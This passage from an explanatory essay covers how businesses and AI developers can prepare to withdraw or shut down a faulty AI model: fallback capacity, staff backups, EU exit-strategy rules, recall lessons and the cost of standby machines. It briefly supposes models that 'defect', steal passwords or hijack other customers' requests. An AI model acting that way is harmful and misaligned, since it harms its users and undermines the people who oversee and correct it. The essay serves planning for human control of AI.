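| Can wait, such as software updates | 8 | Customers postpone it |
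| Optional, such as drafting adverts | 15 | Nobody does it |

Staff do only 5% of the displaced work, slightly less than the roughly 6% that the bank's five remaining clerks could manage. The bank should therefore choose in advance which accounts those clerks will reconcile, probably the ones with the largest payments. It should also have them reconcile some accounts by hand every week so they don't forget how.

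Postponing work helps only in the short term. If the withdrawal lasts 19 days, as the suspension of Fable 5 did, the postponed work builds up, and the rivals have no spare capacity to clear it.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that for certain decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the start than to rely on a fallback. The same is true of any task that can't stop for an hour and that neither another model nor the available staff could take over in that time.

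The withdrawn model's own machines are one large source of extra capacity. If they were also running at 80%, they could handle 50 units, so half of the machines would cover the missing 25. They could run an older version if the developer trusts it, or a rival's model if the rival is willing to put its weights on someone else's computers. Companies would have to settle the security terms beforehand, because they are unlikely to agree on them during an incident.

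### What customers are told to prepare

Security companies quoted by ITPro advise customers to list the models they use, the business processes that depend on them, and the data and systems connected to them. They recommend then writing a fallback plan for the most important processes and avoiding dependence on one provider. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller firms are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. These companies sell security products, but their advice costs little to follow.

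Few customers seem ready. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and the question was about stopping an agent, which is easier than working without one.

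The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan. A hosted model that reconciles a bank's accounts would probably be covered.

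The Act suits an orderly departure better than a sudden shutdown. It requires contracts for critical services to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps serving the bank, but a bank can't use that period if it is leaving a model that steals passwords. Plans that are each sound can also fail together. If every bank names the same rival as its alternative, that rival may have capacity for only a fraction of them. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts for supervisors, who could also ask for each firm's planned alternatives and add up the capacity needed from each supplier.

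### What product recalls show

A recall's reach depends heavily on whether the maker knows who has the product. Cars have registered owners and recall repairs are free, and US regulators have long estimated that owners bring in about three-quarters of recalled cars. Makers of ordinary consumer goods seldom know their buyers, and staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported in 2017 that consumers had returned or corrected only about 6% of the recalled products in their hands.

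Recalling copies of a model also depends on whether the developer knows who has them. A developer that licenses its weights knows its customers, as a carmaker does, but if the model runs at 200 licensed sites, a 75% completion rate leaves 50 running. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who downloaded it, much as a toaster maker doesn't know who bought its product with cash. At a 6% completion rate, a recall of 10,000 downloaded copies would leave 9,400.

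The recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal at the driver, began in 2008 with about 4,000 cars and eventually covered some 67 million airbags in the United States. Manufacturers couldn't make replacements fast enough, so the regulator put older cars in hot, humid regions first, because their airbags were the most likely to explode. It set those priorities years after the first recall, a delay that a developer avoids by ranking its customers before a withdrawal.

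Drug companies have the most developed routines for checking a recall. US rules set five levels of follow-up, ranging from contacting every business that received the drug, to contacting a sample of 10% or 2%, to no check. Under European manufacturing rules, companies should periodically evaluate their recall arrangements, including how they work outside office hours, and consider mock recalls. An AI developer could use the strictest level and contact every reseller and licensee, since there are few of them and one missed copy can matter.

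None of these figures isolates the effect of rehearsal. Car recalls work better than toaster recalls mainly because the owners are easier to find, so a developer that can take only one measure should probably keep an accurate list of who holds its weights.

### The cost of standing by

Spare capacity is expensive. To absorb all the work in the example, the rivals would need 25 more units, a third more than they have, and the extra machines would sit idle in most years.

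The earlier figures suggest spending on procedures first. Of the 2.76 units that preparation was worth, about 2 came from making the response more likely to work, which depends on drills, records and clear authority. The other 0.76 came from reducing the losses a shutdown causes, which requires standby capacity. Standby capacity becomes more valuable as dependence on the model grows. If a shutdown would lose 50 units without a fallback and 10 with one, the fallback is worth 3.05 units, because without it nobody should act on the warning.

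Standby capacity doesn't have to sit idle. Electricity companies give some factories a discount in exchange for the right to cut them off when supply is short, and AI developers could offer a similar discount to customers who accept interruptions. They could also pause training to free machines for displaced customers. Fallbacks are useful in ordinary outages too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that disruptive AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the economy, and that countries should therefore include resilience in their strategies for competing in AI.

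### Whether a ready switch encourages risk

A developer that trusts its off switch may release models it would otherwise hold back. O'Brien and colleagues raise this objection to their own framework, noting that competition already gives companies a reason to play down risks before release. The evidence they found was mixed, with some companies delaying products for safety tests and others rushing them out.

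In the earlier example, preparation reduces the expected loss from about 9 units to 6.2. Preparation could still be worthwhile if it led companies to take somewhat more risk, but the gain disappears once the chance of a correlated defection rises from 10% to about 14.5%. A developer can limit this effect by making release decisions as if it could not withdraw the model, though outsiders would find it hard to verify that it had done so.

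Preparation may also deter the models themselves, and Gruetzemacher counts this among its benefits.

### Fallbacks with the same fault

As with a rollback, the replacement model may have the same fault, even if it comes from a rival developer.

A cautious response to a defection could also remove the fallback. In the scenario from O'Brien and colleagues where a model hijacks other customers' requests, its developer urges the whole industry to keep any model trained with more than 70% of the faulty model's computing power off the internet until researchers have a test for the fault. Most rivals' best models would probably be above that threshold. In the capacity example, the 15 spare units would then be no use for agents that need the internet, and the 60 units that rivals already serve might be restricted too.

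Customers can't prevent this by signing up with a second large developer. The few tasks that are dangerous to stop need a different type of fallback, such as ordinary software, a small single-purpose model, or trained staff. In the example, those tasks are 5 units out of 40, so protecting them this way would cost much less than duplicating everything the model does.
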